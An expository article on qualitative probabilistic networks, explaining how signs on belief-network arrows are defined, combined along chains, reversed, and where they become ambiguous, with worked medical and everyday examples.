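# Qualitative probabilistic networks: reasoning with the signs of influences between variables

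## Belief networks and the signs on their arrows

A qualitative probabilistic network is a diagram in which arrows join uncertain variables and each arrow carries a sign instead of numerical probabilities. A plus on the arrow from "cold" to "sneezing" means that a cold makes sneezing more likely, without specifying by how much. A person or a program can use such signs to work out which way a piece of evidence should move belief in another variable, even one several arrows away. The diagram is based on the belief network (or Bayesian network), which uses numerical probabilities, and a sign makes sense only as a statement about the probabilities in such a network.

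### Variables, arrows and tables

A belief network consists of a graph and a set of tables. The graph has one node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Each arrow runs from a parent to its child, and a variable's descendants are its children, their children and so on. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. If a variable has no parents, its table is a single probability distribution.

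Henrion and Druzdzel (1990), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, used a small network about a man named Harry, who starts to sneeze in the house of a new acquaintance. It has seven variables, each either true or false: cold, allergy, sneezing, cat, dog, paw marks and barking. "Cat" is short for the presence of a cat nearby, and likewise "dog". Six arrows connect them:

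- cold → sneezing
- allergy → sneezing
- cat → allergy
- cat → paw marks
- dog → paw marks
- dog → barking

To get the probability of any complete state of affairs (a cold, no cat, a dog, and so on through all seven), one multiplies the matching entries from the seven tables. With the bar read as "given", the product is

P(cold) × P(cat) × P(dog) × P(allergy | cat) × P(sneezing | cold, allergy) × P(paw marks | cat, dog) × P(barking | dog).

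Cold, cat and dog need one probability each, allergy and barking need two each, and sneezing and paw marks need four each, for a total of 15. Specifying the probability of each of the 128 combinations of these seven true-or-false variables directly would take 127 numbers, since the last follows from the others.

The saving comes from the missing arrows. There is no arrow from cat to sneezing, for instance, because in this model a cat makes Harry sneeze only through an allergy. Someone who knows whether Harry has a cold and whether he has an allergy learns nothing more about the sneezing from hearing that there is a cat. In any belief network, a variable is independent of its non-descendants given the values of its parents. Pearl (1986), in *Distributed Revision of Belief Commitment in Multi-Hypotheses Interpretation*, gave a procedure for drawing a graph with this property. One lists the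 variables in some order and draws arrows to each from the smallest set of earlier variables that makes the other earlier ones irrelevant to it.

Most people who draw such a graph point the arrows from cause to effect, and Druzdzel and van der Gaag (1995) recommend this in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*. The arithmetic does not require it. Henrion and Druzdzel note that Bayes' rule lets one reverse an arrow, even though causation itself cannot be reversed. They treat causal knowledge as a useful addition to the network, mainly because people find it easier to reason from cause to effect than from effect to cause.

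### When evidence passes from one variable to another

Suppose Harry hears barking. Whether this should change how strongly he believes he has a cold depends on the paths between the two variables and on what he has already observed. A path can follow each arrow in either direction. At each variable in the middle of a path, two arrows meet in one of three ways.

| Connection | Example | Middle variable not observed | Middle variable observed |
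|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | cat → allergy → sneezing | evidence passes | evidence stops |
| Divergent | allergy ← cat → paw marks | evidence passes | evidence stops |
| Convergent | cold → sneezing ← allergy | evidence stops | evidence passes |

In the chain, a cat makes an allergy more likely and so makes sneezing more likely. The inference also works in reverse, since sneezing is some reason to suspect an allergy and therefore a cat. Once a doctor establishes that Harry has an allergy, the cat and the sneezing have no further bearing on each other. The divergent case works in the same way. Paw marks suggest a cat, and a cat suggests an allergy, but once Harry has seen the cat, the paw marks no longer affect how likely his allergy is.

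Convergent arrows behave in the opposite way, and they cause most of the difficulty with signs. A cold and an allergy are unrelated as long as nobody knows whether Harry is sneezing. In Pearl's example, either a burglary or an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm. Seismic data should not change anyone's opinion about a burglary merely because both events might trigger the alarm later. Once the alarm has sounded, however, the two events become relevant to each other. Suermondt and Cooper (1988), in *Updating Probabilities in Multiply-Connected Belief Networks*, reason that each parent of an observed variable is a possible explanation of the observation, so news about one parent affects how much the others still have to explain.

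Observing a descendant of the node where the arrows meet also opens a convergent connection. If the network had another arrow from sneezing to "the host offers a handkerchief", then seeing the host offer one would make cold and allergy dependent, even for someone who had not heard the sneeze.

A longer path transmits evidence only if every connection along it does. The only path from barking to cold runs through dog, paw marks, cat, allergy and sneezing, with convergent connections at paw marks and sneezing. Barking therefore gives Harry no information about a cold unless he has evidence of both the paw marks and the sneezing. Even then, the path is blocked at cat if he has seen for himself whether there is a cat.

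This test is called d-separation. A set of observations d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1989), in *d-Separation*, give a procedure that finds all the variables separated from a given one in time proportional to the number of arrows. They also restate two results about what the graph alone can show. Every independence that d-separation finds holds whatever numbers the tables contain. Any independence that it misses fails under some choice of numbers, so no method that uses only the graph could have found it. Evidence therefore has no effect when every path is blocked. An open path allows an effect, but particular tables may still cancel it out.

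### One path or several

A network is singly connected if there is at most one path between any two of its variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. It is multiply connected if some pair has more than one. Harry's network is singly connected. If dogs could also bring on his allergy, an extra arrow from dog to allergy would make the network multiply connected, because that arrow and the route through paw marks and cat would both connect dog to allergy. The route counts as a path even when the paw marks are unobserved and therefore block it.

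The distinction matters first for numerical calculation. In a singly connected network, each variable can update its probabilities from messages sent by its neighbours, and the process stops because no message returns to where it started. Suermondt and Cooper show how this method fails when there is a loop, using a network with arrows from A to B and C, and from B and C to D. When evidence about A arrives, B and C each pass on their updated probabilities, and D combines them as though they were unrelated. Written out in full, the result includes products in which B's share is calculated with A true and C's share with A false, so an impossible combination contributes to the answer.

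Pearl devised a remedy, developed further by Suermondt and Cooper, that fixes the values of a few variables to cut all the loops, works through each case separately and then averages over the cases. The number of cases grows quickly with the number of fixed variables, and ten two-valued variables give 1,024. Suermondt and Cooper observe that most networks built for practical purposes are multiply connected, and that forcing them to be singly connected could make them unnatural. A method of reasoning that works only in singly connected networks therefore excludes most practical networks.

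### The cost of numbers

Filling in the tables is usually the hardest part of building a belief network. For a variable with c possible values, whose n parents have s₁, s₂, …, sₙ values, Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give the count as

(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ) × (c − 1).

If every variable is true-or-false, a variable with n parents needs 2ⁿ probabilities. Sneezing, with two parents, needs four. Adding a third cause, such as pepper, would make it eight, and ten causes would make it 1,024. Variables with more possible values need more probabilities, so a three-valued variable with three three-valued parents needs 54.

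Data can supply these numbers only if there are enough cases for every combination of parent values. Drury and colleagues describe a cardiovascular network whose builders had 205,087 health records, but that is unusual. Of 44 network models of ecosystem services in one review they cite, only eight relied on data alone. The others used expert judgement, 13 of them with nothing learned from data.

Experts find it hard to supply the probabilities. Each entry in a large table is the probability of an effect under one exact combination of many conditions, and *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) notes that people without training in probability struggle to grasp such judgements. Experts' knowledge is also often in the wrong form. Druzdzel and van der Gaag point out that medical literature tends to report how often a disease produces a symptom,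 but usually omits how often the symptom appears without the disease. In their example network, HIV infection has needle sharing, sexual intercourse and condom use as parents. The table for infection needs eight numbers, none easy to obtain, but hardly anyone would hesitate over the directions of influence, since needle sharing and intercourse raise the risk and condom use lowers it.

Some evidence suggests that people prefer to think this way. When Henrion and Druzdzel asked subjects to reason aloud about Harry's sneezing, most gave qualitative answers fairly easily and hardly used numerical probabilities. This supports the case for signs only indirectly, because the subjects were working through a short puzzle and were not specialists building a medical model.

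Michael Wellman, who introduced qualitative probabilistic networks, had a different reason for preferring signs, one that would apply even if experts could easily supply numbers. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, 1988), he argued that the size of an influence usually depends on circumstances, while its direction often does not. How strongly a poor result on a cardiac stress test points to coronary disease varies with the patient's age and smoking habits, but coronary disease tends to reduce exercise tolerance at any age, in smokers and non-smokers alike. A table of numbers that fits one hospital's patients may mislead in another town, where the signs can be reused with less risk. Wellman added that this robustness depends on how well the signs capture the causal structure of the subject.

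Replacing probabilities with signs loses a lot of information. A network that contains only signs places no constraint on how probable any event is. Harry can use it to conclude that barking should make him more confident of something, but not that he should be 60 percent confident.

### The four signs

The remaining question is whether a piece of evidence raises, lowers or leaves unchanged the belief in a given variable. The answer is plus (+), minus (−), zero (0), or a question mark (?) if the direction is unknown, varies with circumstances or does not follow from the network. A plus means only that belief will not fall, and a minus means only that it will not rise.

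The same four symbols have two uses. A sign on an arrow records the network builder's judgement about a parent and its child. All six arrows in Harry's network carry a plus. The sign between two variables further apart, or between an effect and its cause, must be derived. By Wellman's convention, a missing arrow stands for a zero. An arrow with a question mark therefore has to be drawn, even though its sign gives no direction, because otherwise the reader would assume that the two variables have no direct influence on each other.

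Wellman's thesis illustrates both uses with the heart drug digitalis. The drug reduces conduction in the heart, which slows the heart rate and so helps patients whose hearts beat too fast. It also increases automaticity, the tendency of heart tissue to fire by itself, which raises the risk of a fatal rhythm. Each of these steps has a clear sign, and together they imply that digitalis slows the heart. But the effect of a larger dose on the patient's overall welfare gets a question mark, because the benefit and the danger have opposite signs and the signs don't show which is greater.

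### Where the idea came from

Wellman developed qualitative probabilistic networks for planning under uncertainty. His thesis describes SUDO-PLANNER, a program meant to discard foolish medical plans, such as operating only if a test suggests that surgery will be ineffective, and leave the real dilemmas for closer study. Ruling out a foolish plan rarely requires exact probabilities. In *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, an early paper on the subject, Wellman conceded that conclusions from signs are much weaker than those from full distributions, but argued that they are good enough for this kind of work.

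Researchers had long drawn diagrams with plus and minus signs, often without saying exactly what the signs meant. In *Probabilistic Semantics for Qualitative Influences*, Wellman (1987) defined the signs in terms of probability, choosing the definition so that signs could combine along a chain of arrows. *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, is the standard account.

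Wellman's procedure answered a question by reversing arrows and removing variables until only the relationship of interest remained. Henrion and Druzdzel proposed an alternative in 1990. They had noticed that some of their subjects traced the effect of a clue from one event to the next, such as from the barking to the dog and from the dog to the paw marks. Their scheme likewise passes signs from variable to variable and leaves the graph intact, so its steps can also serve as an explanation. They limited it to singly connected networks of two-valued variables.

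Both limits were hard to remove. *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 1993) extended the scheme to multiply connected networks, where conflicting paths often produce question marks. *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks* (Carter, 2022) showed that many of the inferences researchers had been drawing for variables with more than two values are mathematically false.

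## What a positive influence asserts

The plus on the arrow from cold to sneezing stands for a pair of inequalities between entries in the table for sneezing. Sneezing has one other parent, allergy. The plus means that a cold does not make sneezing less likely if Harry has an allergy, and also does not make it less likely if he has none. Wellman's definition covers any arrow from A to B when both variables are true-or-false. With a and b short for "A is true" and "B is true", A positively influences B if

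P(b | a, x) ≥ P(b | not-a, x)

for every combination x of values of B's other parents. A negative influence has ≤ in place of ≥, and a zero influence has =.

Renooij, van der Gaag and Parsons, in *Context-specific Sign-propagation in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, give an example with invented numbers, in which typhoid fever and a change in the gut's bacteria can each cause diarrhoea. The probabilities of diarrhoea are:

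| | Bacteria changed | Bacteria unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Typhoid fever | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| No typhoid fever | 0.15 | 0.01 |

In each column the upper number is larger, so typhoid fever positively influences diarrhoea. In each row the left-hand number is larger, so the change in bacteria also positively influences diarrhoea. The sizes of the differences don't affect the signs. If the numbers in the top row were 0.16 and 0.02, both arrows would still have a plus sign.

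The two signs fix part of the order of the four numbers. The entry with both causes is the highest and the entry with neither is the lowest, allowing for ties, but the entry for typhoid alone could be higher or lower than the entry for changed bacteria alone. *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* describes the same kind of partial order for an effect with three parents. Its table has eight entries, and eight different numbers can be ordered in 40,320 ways. Three signed arrows rule out all but 48 of them.

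### Thresholds and stochastic dominance

Heart rate and the severity of a disease have more than two values, so "more likely" needs a more careful definition. Wellman has the network builder put each variable's values in order, and then compares the chances of reaching each level. A positively influences B if

P(B ≥ b₀ | a₁, x) ≥ P(B ≥ b₀ | a₂, x)

for every pair of values a₁ > a₂, every threshold b₀ and every combination x of the other parents' values. If true ranks above false, this reduces to the earlier definition for two-valued variables.

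The sign of an influence depends on how each variable's values are ordered. Renooij (1996), in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks (the Binary Case)*, uses a baseball example in which the distance to the fences has a negative influence on a batter's chance of running four bases. The influence is negative because "far away" ranks above "close by", and reversing that ranking would make it positive.

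Carter gives an example with two variables, X and Y, that each take the values 1, 2 and 3. Each row below shows the distribution of Y for one value of X, followed by the probabilities that Y is at least 2 and at least 3.

| X | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 | Y ≥ 2 | Y ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.154 | 0.231 | 0.385 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.727 | 0.364 |

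The last two columns both rise from top to bottom, and Y is always at least 1, so X positively influences Y. The probability of a single value of Y can still fall as X rises. When X goes from 2 to 3, the probability that Y equals 2 falls from 0.375 to 0.364, because some probability has moved up to the value 3.

This relation between the rows is first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another if its chance of reaching each threshold is at least as high. Here the row for X = 3 dominates the row for X = 2, which dominates the row for X = 1. A single plus can therefore stand for many inequalities. Druzdzel and van der Gaag write one inequality for each combination of a threshold, a pair of parent values and a context. Leaving aside the lowest threshold, Carter's example has six inequalities, and it would have 18 if Y had another three-valued parent.

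Comparing averages would be simpler, but the result can depend on the scale. Suppose one treatment produces a concentration of either 1 or 100, with equal probability, and another always produces 20. The first has the higher average, 50.5 against 20. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the second has the higher average, 1.3 against 1. Wellman wanted signs that would stay the same when the scale changed in this way, since a variable like automaticity has no natural unit. Dominance meets this requirement because if one distribution dominates another, its average is at least as high on every scale that preserves the order of the values.

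Dominance cannot rank every pair of distributions. In the example, the concentration is more likely to reach 100 under the first treatment and more likely to reach 20 under the second, so neither treatment dominates. An arrow from the choice of treatment to the concentration would need a question mark. Wellman accepted this limitation because he could show that dominance is the weakest definition that compares B's distributions at different values of A, agrees with the two-valued case, and lets signs combine along a chain.

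### Influences that are sometimes zero

The inequality allows equality, so a plus means "does not lower", and the influence may vanish in some contexts. Renooij and colleagues illustrate this with surgery for cancer of the oesophagus, again using invented numbers. Smokers who have the operation develop a lung complication with probability 0.75, and the probability is zero for everyone else. The arrow from surgery to complications carries a plus, which hides the fact that surgery does not change a non-smoker's risk.

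A strict inequality would exclude such cases, along with many ordinary mechanisms that have a threshold. For example, an alarm might sound when at least two of its three sensors are triggered. Triggering the first sensor raises the probability of an alarm from 0 to 1 if exactly one of the others has been triggered. Otherwise it has no effect, because the alarm either stays silent or is already sounding. All three sensors positively influence the alarm under Wellman's definition, but none of them would under a strict one.

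The signs overlap because an influence that is zero in every context also satisfies the definitions of plus and minus. If an expert says the sign is plus and the data support a minus, both signs can be correct only if the influence is zero.

### Every context

The inequality must hold for every combination of the other parents' values. Renooij and van der Gaag, in *Exploiting Non-monotonic Influences in Qualitative Belief Networks*, show what can happen when it holds only on average. Their example concerns the spread of oesophageal cancer to the lymph nodes in the neck. One parent is the location of the tumour, and the other is whether the cancer has reached distant lymph nodes or only nearby ones. The neck nodes count as nearby for a tumour in the upper third of the oesophagus and as distant for one lower down. The probabilities that the neck nodes are affected are:

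| | Tumour in lower two-thirds | Tumour in upper third |
|---|---|---|
| Distant nodes affected | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Only nearby nodes affected | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In this network, 90 percent of tumours are in the lower two-thirds, whatever the extent of the spread. Averaged over location, the probability of cancer in the neck nodes is 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.41 if distant nodes are affected, and 0.9 × 0.00 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.10 if only nearby ones are. Distant spread raises the probability on average, but for upper tumours the probability falls from 1.00 to 0.95. Because the direction of the effect depends on the tumour's location, the arrow from the extent of the spread to the neck nodes must have a question mark.

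Wellman objected that a sign based on averages would be invalid in specific contexts. For example, a doctor who already knew the tumour was in the upper third would draw the wrong conclusion from a plus. The average also depends on the mix of patients. If fewer than one in eight tumours were in the lower two-thirds, distant spread would lower the average probability, even if the four numbers in the table stayed the same.

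A sign therefore belongs to a particular graph. If the builder left out the tumour's location, the arrow from spread to neck nodes would get a plus, and adding location would change it to a question mark. But Druzdzel and Henrion note in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* that a sign that holds in every context stays the same when another parent is unobserved. The probability of B is then a weighted average over that parent's values. If no term in the average falls when A rises, the average cannot fall either, provided that A does not change the weights.

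### Correlation and causation

Carter notes that all definitions of positive dependence, including positive correlation, agree for two variables with two values each. But when a third variable is involved, the correlation between the two can have the opposite sign to the arrow between them.

Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to severe cases. The drug lowers the risk of death from 0.60 to 0.40 in severe cases and from 0.10 to 0.05 in mild ones, so the arrow from drug to death has a minus sign. If 80 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients are severe cases, then 33 percent of treated patients die, compared with 20 percent of untreated patients, and taking the drug is positively correlated with dying. The correlation mixes the drug's effect with the effect of severity, which influences both treatment and death, whereas the arrow's sign is defined by comparing treated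 and untreated patients of equal severity.

A positive influence of A on B does not establish that A causes B. Druzdzel and Henrion describe the conditions behind their signs as probabilistic rather than causal, and Wellman deliberately left time and mechanism out of his definition. He compared it with the philosopher Patrick Suppes's probabilistic account of causation. For true-or-false events, Suppes used the same inequality but did not require it to hold in every context. He also classed a cause as spurious if an earlier common cause explained the relation.

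Harry's paw marks show the difference between influence and cause. A cat makes paw marks more likely, and paw marks make it more likely that there is a cat. For two-valued variables, the inequality always holds in reverse as well, but it may not when variables have more values. An arrow from paw marks to cat could therefore carry a correct plus, even though Harry could not get rid of the cat by wiping the floor.

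### Zero and the missing arrow

A zero influence means that B is independent of A once the values of B's other parents are known, so a missing arrow can represent it. Renooij points out that variables joined by an arrow can also be independent in this sense. Even an arrow with a plus may turn out to have equal probabilities throughout its table. A missing arrow rules out only a direct influence. A cat, for example, still affects Harry's sneezing through his allergy.

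An arrow can't be left out of the graph just because its effects cancel on average. For example, a staircase lamp with two switches may be wired as an exclusive-or, so that it is on when exactly one switch is up. Putting the upstairs switch up raises the probability of light from 0 to 1 if the downstairs switch is down, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if the downstairs switch is up. Someone who considers both positions of the downstairs switch equally likely gives the lamp a 50 percent chance of being on, whichever way the upstairs switch points. The upstairs switch's average influence is therefore zero, although the two switches together determine whether the lamp is on. The graph needs an arrow from each switch to the lamp, and both arrows need a question mark.

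### What a question mark can mean

A question mark on an arrow may mean only that the network's builder does not know the sign of the influence. For example, the builder may not know whether a new drug's influence on blood pressure is positive, negative or zero.

In other cases the builder knows that the influence varies. The neck-node example has a question mark because the influence is positive for lower tumours and negative for upper ones. Renooij and van der Gaag object that using the same symbol for both situations discards this knowledge, which would determine the sign once a doctor located the tumour. They propose a way to record it, which is one of several methods for handling ambiguous signs.

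A derivation can also produce a question mark, even if every arrow has a definite sign. In the diarrhoea example, Renooij and colleagues include antibiotics as a parent of both typhoid fever and the change in bacteria. Antibiotics reduce the chance of typhoid fever, which makes diarrhoea less likely, but they also disturb the gut's bacteria, which makes it more likely. The overall influence can't be derived from the signs because they don't indicate which effect is larger. It is negative in the full network, where the probability of diarrhoea is about 0.35 without antibiotics and 0.09 with them.

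Definitions of the question mark differ accordingly. For Wellman, it is always correct because it rules nothing out, so replacing a plus with a question mark only loses information. Renooij (1996) uses it only when an influence is not positive, negative or zero. Bolt, van der Gaag and Renooij (2003), in *Introducing Situational Influences in QPNs*, take it to mean that the sign depends on the current state of the network. This fits the neck nodes but not the drug whose effect is unknown. Wellman's reading is the safest when you don't know why a network contains a question mark.

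### A dose that helps and then harms

An influence can also change direction as the parent's own value increases. Suppose patients recover with probability 0.20 on a low dose of a drug, 0.70 on a medium dose and 0.60 on a high one. Raising the dose from low to medium makes recovery more likely, but raising it further makes recovery less likely, so the arrow from dose to recovery needs a question mark even if recovery has no other parents.

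Weaker definitions would give this arrow a plus. If equal numbers of patients receive each dose, dose and recovery are positively correlated. They also satisfy a condition called quadrant dependence, which compares groups of patients whose dose is at or below some level. The recovery rate rises from 0.20 among those on the low dose to 0.45 among those on at most the medium dose and 0.50 among all patients. Wellman considered quadrant dependence as a definition and found that it would allow signs to combine along chains, but he rejected it because a decision-maker chooses a single value. A doctor has to prescribe a specific dose, and a plus on this arrow would wrongly favour the high dose over the medium one.

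The builder could get a valid plus by ranking the doses low, high, medium, from least to most likely to lead to recovery. But every other arrow leaving the dose variable would have to use the same ranking. If side effects become steadily more likely as the dose increases, the arrow from dose to side effects would then need a question mark instead of a plus.

It is usually better to add the variables through which the drug acts, as Wellman did with conduction and automaticity in the digitalis network. Each arrow then has a definite sign, and a doctor can trace the remaining ambiguity to separate paths for benefit and harm.

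## Signs along chains and across divergent arrows

We can infer that digitalis slows the heart by multiplying the minus sign on the arrow from digitalis to conduction by the plus sign on the arrow from conduction to heart rate. For true-or-false variables, a few lines of algebra show why signs multiply and what network structure the rule requires.

### The chain rule

Suppose A has an arrow to B, B has an arrow to C, and A affects C only through B. The probability of C given A is then an average over the two values of B:

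P(c | a) = P(c | b) × P(b | a) + P(c | not-b) × P(not-b | a).

Without the assumption about A, the equation would need P(c | a, b) and P(c | a, not-b). A drops out because it has no further bearing on C for someone who knows the value of B. The same equation holds with not-a in place of a. Subtracting the second version from the first gives

P(c | a) − P(c | not-a) = [P(b | a) − P(b | not-a)] × [P(c | b) − P(c | not-b)].

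Each bracket is the difference one variable makes to the probability of the next. *Screening off generalized* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2021) traces the mathematics to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's posthumous book *The Direction of Time*.

Henrion and Druzdzel supplied numbers for Harry's network that can serve as a check. A cat causes an allergy attack with probability 0.8, and nothing else does, so the first difference is 0.8. If Harry has no cold, an allergy raises the probability of sneezing from 0 to 0.9, and a cat raises it by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If he has a cold, he is likely to sneeze anyway, so an allergy raises the probability only from 0.90 to 0.99, and a cat raises it by 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072. The effect is ten times as large without a cold, but its sign is plus in both cases. When B or C has other parents, one repeats the calculation for each combination of their values.

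### Multiplying signs

The sign of a product depends only on the signs of its factors, so a network builder who has no numbers can still work out the sign of A's influence on C. The sign product, ⊗, has this table:

| ⊗ | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **−** | − | + | 0 | ? |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **?** | ? | ? | 0 | ? |

Two negative influences in a chain combine into a positive one. If a vaccination makes flu less likely, and flu makes a person less likely to be at work on Monday, then the vaccination makes that person more likely to be at work. *Transitivity and partial screening off* describes the same fact in philosophers' terms, stating that positive support carries over from one end of such a chain to the other but disconfirmation does not.

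A zero anywhere in the chain gives zero, even next to a question mark, because zero times an unknown number is zero. Otherwise, a single question mark makes the whole chain ambiguous. Two question marks do not cancel, since the two unknown signs may differ. A chain with neither zeros nor question marks is positive if it contains an even number of minuses and negative if it contains an odd number. The beneficial side of the digitalis network has a third arrow, a minus from heart rate to the patient's welfare, so the sign of that chain is − ⊗ + ⊗ − = +.

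### Influence weakens along a chain

The signs give only the direction of an influence, but the equation also gives its strength. Suppose that in a chain A → B → C → D, A raises the probability of B by 0.6, B raises that of C by 0.5, and C lowers that of D by 0.4. A then raises the probability of C by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and changes that of D by 0.30 × (−0.4) = −0.12, which is a weaker effect than that of any of the three links.

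An influence weakens at each link of a chain unless the link is deterministic, because the differences in probability multiply and none can be larger than 1 in size. Ten links of 0.8 each leave a difference of about 0.11. A program working with signs would report the same plus for one link as for ten, so the sign at the end of a long chain can be correct but matter little in practice.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg put this in terms of evidence. If p supports r only through q, then learning p cannot make r more probable than learning q would. For example, with Henrion and Druzdzel's numbers and a probability of 0.08 that Harry has a cold, he sneezes with probability 0.91 if he has an allergy and 0.74 if there is a cat.

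### Reversing an arrow

Harry usually observes effects and wonders about their causes, so he also needs the sign of an influence against the direction of the arrow. With two-valued variables it is the same in both directions. To see why, let

D = P(a, b) − P(a) × P(b).

D measures how much more often A and B are true together than they would be if they were independent. One can write P(b | a) as P(a, b) / P(a), and P(b | not-a) as [P(b) − P(a, b)] / P(not-a). Putting the two over a common denominator gives

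P(b | a) − P(b | not-a) = D / [P(a) × P(not-a)].

D does not change when A and B trade places, so P(a | b) − P(a | not-b) must equal D / [P(b) × P(not-b)]. Eliminating D leaves

P(a | b) − P(a | not-b) = [P(b | a) − P(b | not-a)] × P(a)P(not-a) / [P(b)P(not-b)].

The last factor is positive as long as neither A nor B is certain or impossible, so the sign is preserved. Carter showed that it may not be preserved for variables with more than two values.

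Reversing an influence can change its strength a great deal, as Renooij notes. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test comes back positive for 90 percent of those who have it and 10 percent of those who don't. The disease raises the probability of a positive test by 0.8. A positive test, compared with a negative one, raises the probability of the disease by less than 0.009, because most positive results come from the many healthy people. Reversal can also strengthen an influence. A cat raises the probability of Harry's allergy by 0.8, but the allergy raises the probability of a cat by about 0.98, since in this model only a cat can cause the allergy.

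### Why reversal adds arrows

Reversing an arrow in the graph can require adding another. Suppose someone replaces allergy → sneezing with sneezing → allergy. The table for sneezing can then no longer include allergy as a parent, because that would create a cycle. But a cat still makes sneezing more likely, so sneezing needs a direct arrow from cat to replace the old path through allergy.

Allergy also needs an arrow from cold. In Henrion and Druzdzel's numbers, if Harry is sneezing and has no cold, he must have an allergy. If he is sneezing and has a cold, the probability of an allergy is only about 0.09. A table that gave the probability of allergy from sneezing and cat alone would not show this difference. Wellman states the general rule that when an arrow is reversed, each of the two variables gains the other's parents.

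The new arrow from cat to sneezing gets a plus by the chain rule, + ⊗ + = +. The arrow from cold to allergy gets a question mark, although the arrows from cold and allergy to sneezing both had a plus. Wellman gives an example with two independent causes, A and W, each true with probability 0.5. Their effect B has probability 0.1 with neither cause, 0.9 with both and 0.2 with one of them alone. If the probability of B with only the other cause is below 0.45, W makes A more likely once B has occurred, and if it is above 0.45, W makes A less likely. Both original arrows carry a plus in either case, so their signs cannot determine the sign of the new arrow.

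Reversing an arrow a second time does not recover all the information lost in the first reversal. When the arrow between allergy and sneezing is reversed again, Wellman's rules give it the correct plus. But the arrow from cold to sneezing, which began with a plus, now has a question mark, and the unnecessary arrow between cold and allergy remains. Wellman therefore suggests storing the original signs before reversing any arrows.

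Henrion and Druzdzel's scheme avoids the problem by leaving the arrows where they are. To reason from sneezing to allergy, one multiplies by the sign on allergy → sneezing, just as in the forward direction. If Harry doesn't know whether he has a cold, the sign stays positive after averaging over the two possibilities. If he does know, the reversal formula still applies, with every probability in it conditional on what he knows about the cold.

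### Two effects of one cause

Evidence passes from paw marks to allergy through their common parent, cat. As Henrion and Druzdzel point out, this combines a reversal, from paw marks to cat, with a forward step, from cat to allergy. If cat is the only connection between paw marks and allergy,

P(allergy | paw marks) − P(allergy | no paw marks) = [P(cat | paw marks) − P(cat | no paw marks)] × [P(allergy | cat) − P(allergy | no cat)].

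In the numerical version of Harry's network, the probability of a cat is 0.1. Dogs and a few other things can also leave marks, so the probability of paw marks is 0.57 if there is a cat and 0.15 if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a cat is 0.30 if Harry sees paw marks and 0.05 if he doesn't, a difference of 0.25. Multiplying this by 0.8 gives a difference of 0.20 in the probability of an allergy, from 0.04 without paw marks to 0.24 with them.

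The sign between two effects of one cause is the product of the signs on the arrows from the cause to each effect. A power cut makes it less likely that the lights are on and less likely that the fridge is running. The product of two minuses is a plus, so lights in the window are evidence that the fridge is running. A power cut makes candles more likely, and the product of a plus and a minus is a minus, so candles in the window are evidence that the fridge isn't running.

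The same rule applies to longer paths that contain no convergent connection, and Bolt and colleagues state it in this general form. Such a path may run first against the arrows and then with them, but it can turn only once, at a common cause. The path from sneezing back through allergy to cat, and then forward to paw marks, has three arrows with plus signs, so a sneeze is some evidence that there are paw marks. If two arrows on a path meet head to head, the signs of the arrows are not enough to determine the sign of the path.

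### When A affects C by another route

The chain rule requires that A affect C only through B. An example shows what can go wrong otherwise. A whole number from 1 to 10 is drawn, with all ten equally likely. A is true if the number is 1 or 2, B if it is 2 or 3, and C if it is 3 or 4.

A and C are never both true. The probability of C is 0 if A is true and 1/4 if A is false, so A has a negative influence on C, with a difference of −1/4. Multiplying the differences from A to B and from B to C gives the wrong sign. The probability of B is 1/2 if A is true and 1/8 if A is false, and the probability of C is 1/2 if B is true and 1/8 if B is false, so the product is 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64.

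B fails to separate A from C here. Someone who knows that B is true has narrowed the number down to 2 or 3. If A is also true, the number is 2 and C is false. If A is false, the number is 3 and C is true. Atkinson and Peijnenburg adapt an identity from the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji that measures the damage. It adds two terms to the chain rule. The term for cases where B is true is

[P(c | a, b) − P(c | not-a, b)] × P(b | a) × P(b | not-a) / P(b),

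and the term for cases where B is false has not-b in place of b throughout. With these two terms, the equation holds for any three events with well-defined conditional probabilities. In the example the first is −20/64 and the second is −5/64. Added to the 9/64 from the chain, they give −16/64, or −1/4.

A belief network for these events would need an arrow from A to C with a minus sign. The chain A → B → C would still have a plus sign, but it would no longer be the only path. The mistake is therefore omitting that arrow from the graph, and someone who trusts the graph cannot discover the mistake from the signs.

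### The debate about transitivity

Philosophers have discussed the same difficulty as a question about evidence. They say that x supports y if learning x raises the probability of y, and ask when support is transitive, meaning that x supports z whenever x supports y and y supports z. Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* gives a counterexample to transitivity with a playing card. Learning that the card is a heart raises the probability that it is red, and learning that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond, but a heart cannot be a diamond.

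In *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003), Shogenji answered that support is transitive if y "screens off" x from z, meaning that once we know whether y is true, x makes no difference to the probability of z. A chain in a belief network already satisfies this condition. Atkinson and Peijnenburg note that Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober proved the corresponding result for probabilistic causality in 1983, and conjecture that Reichenbach knew of it much earlier.

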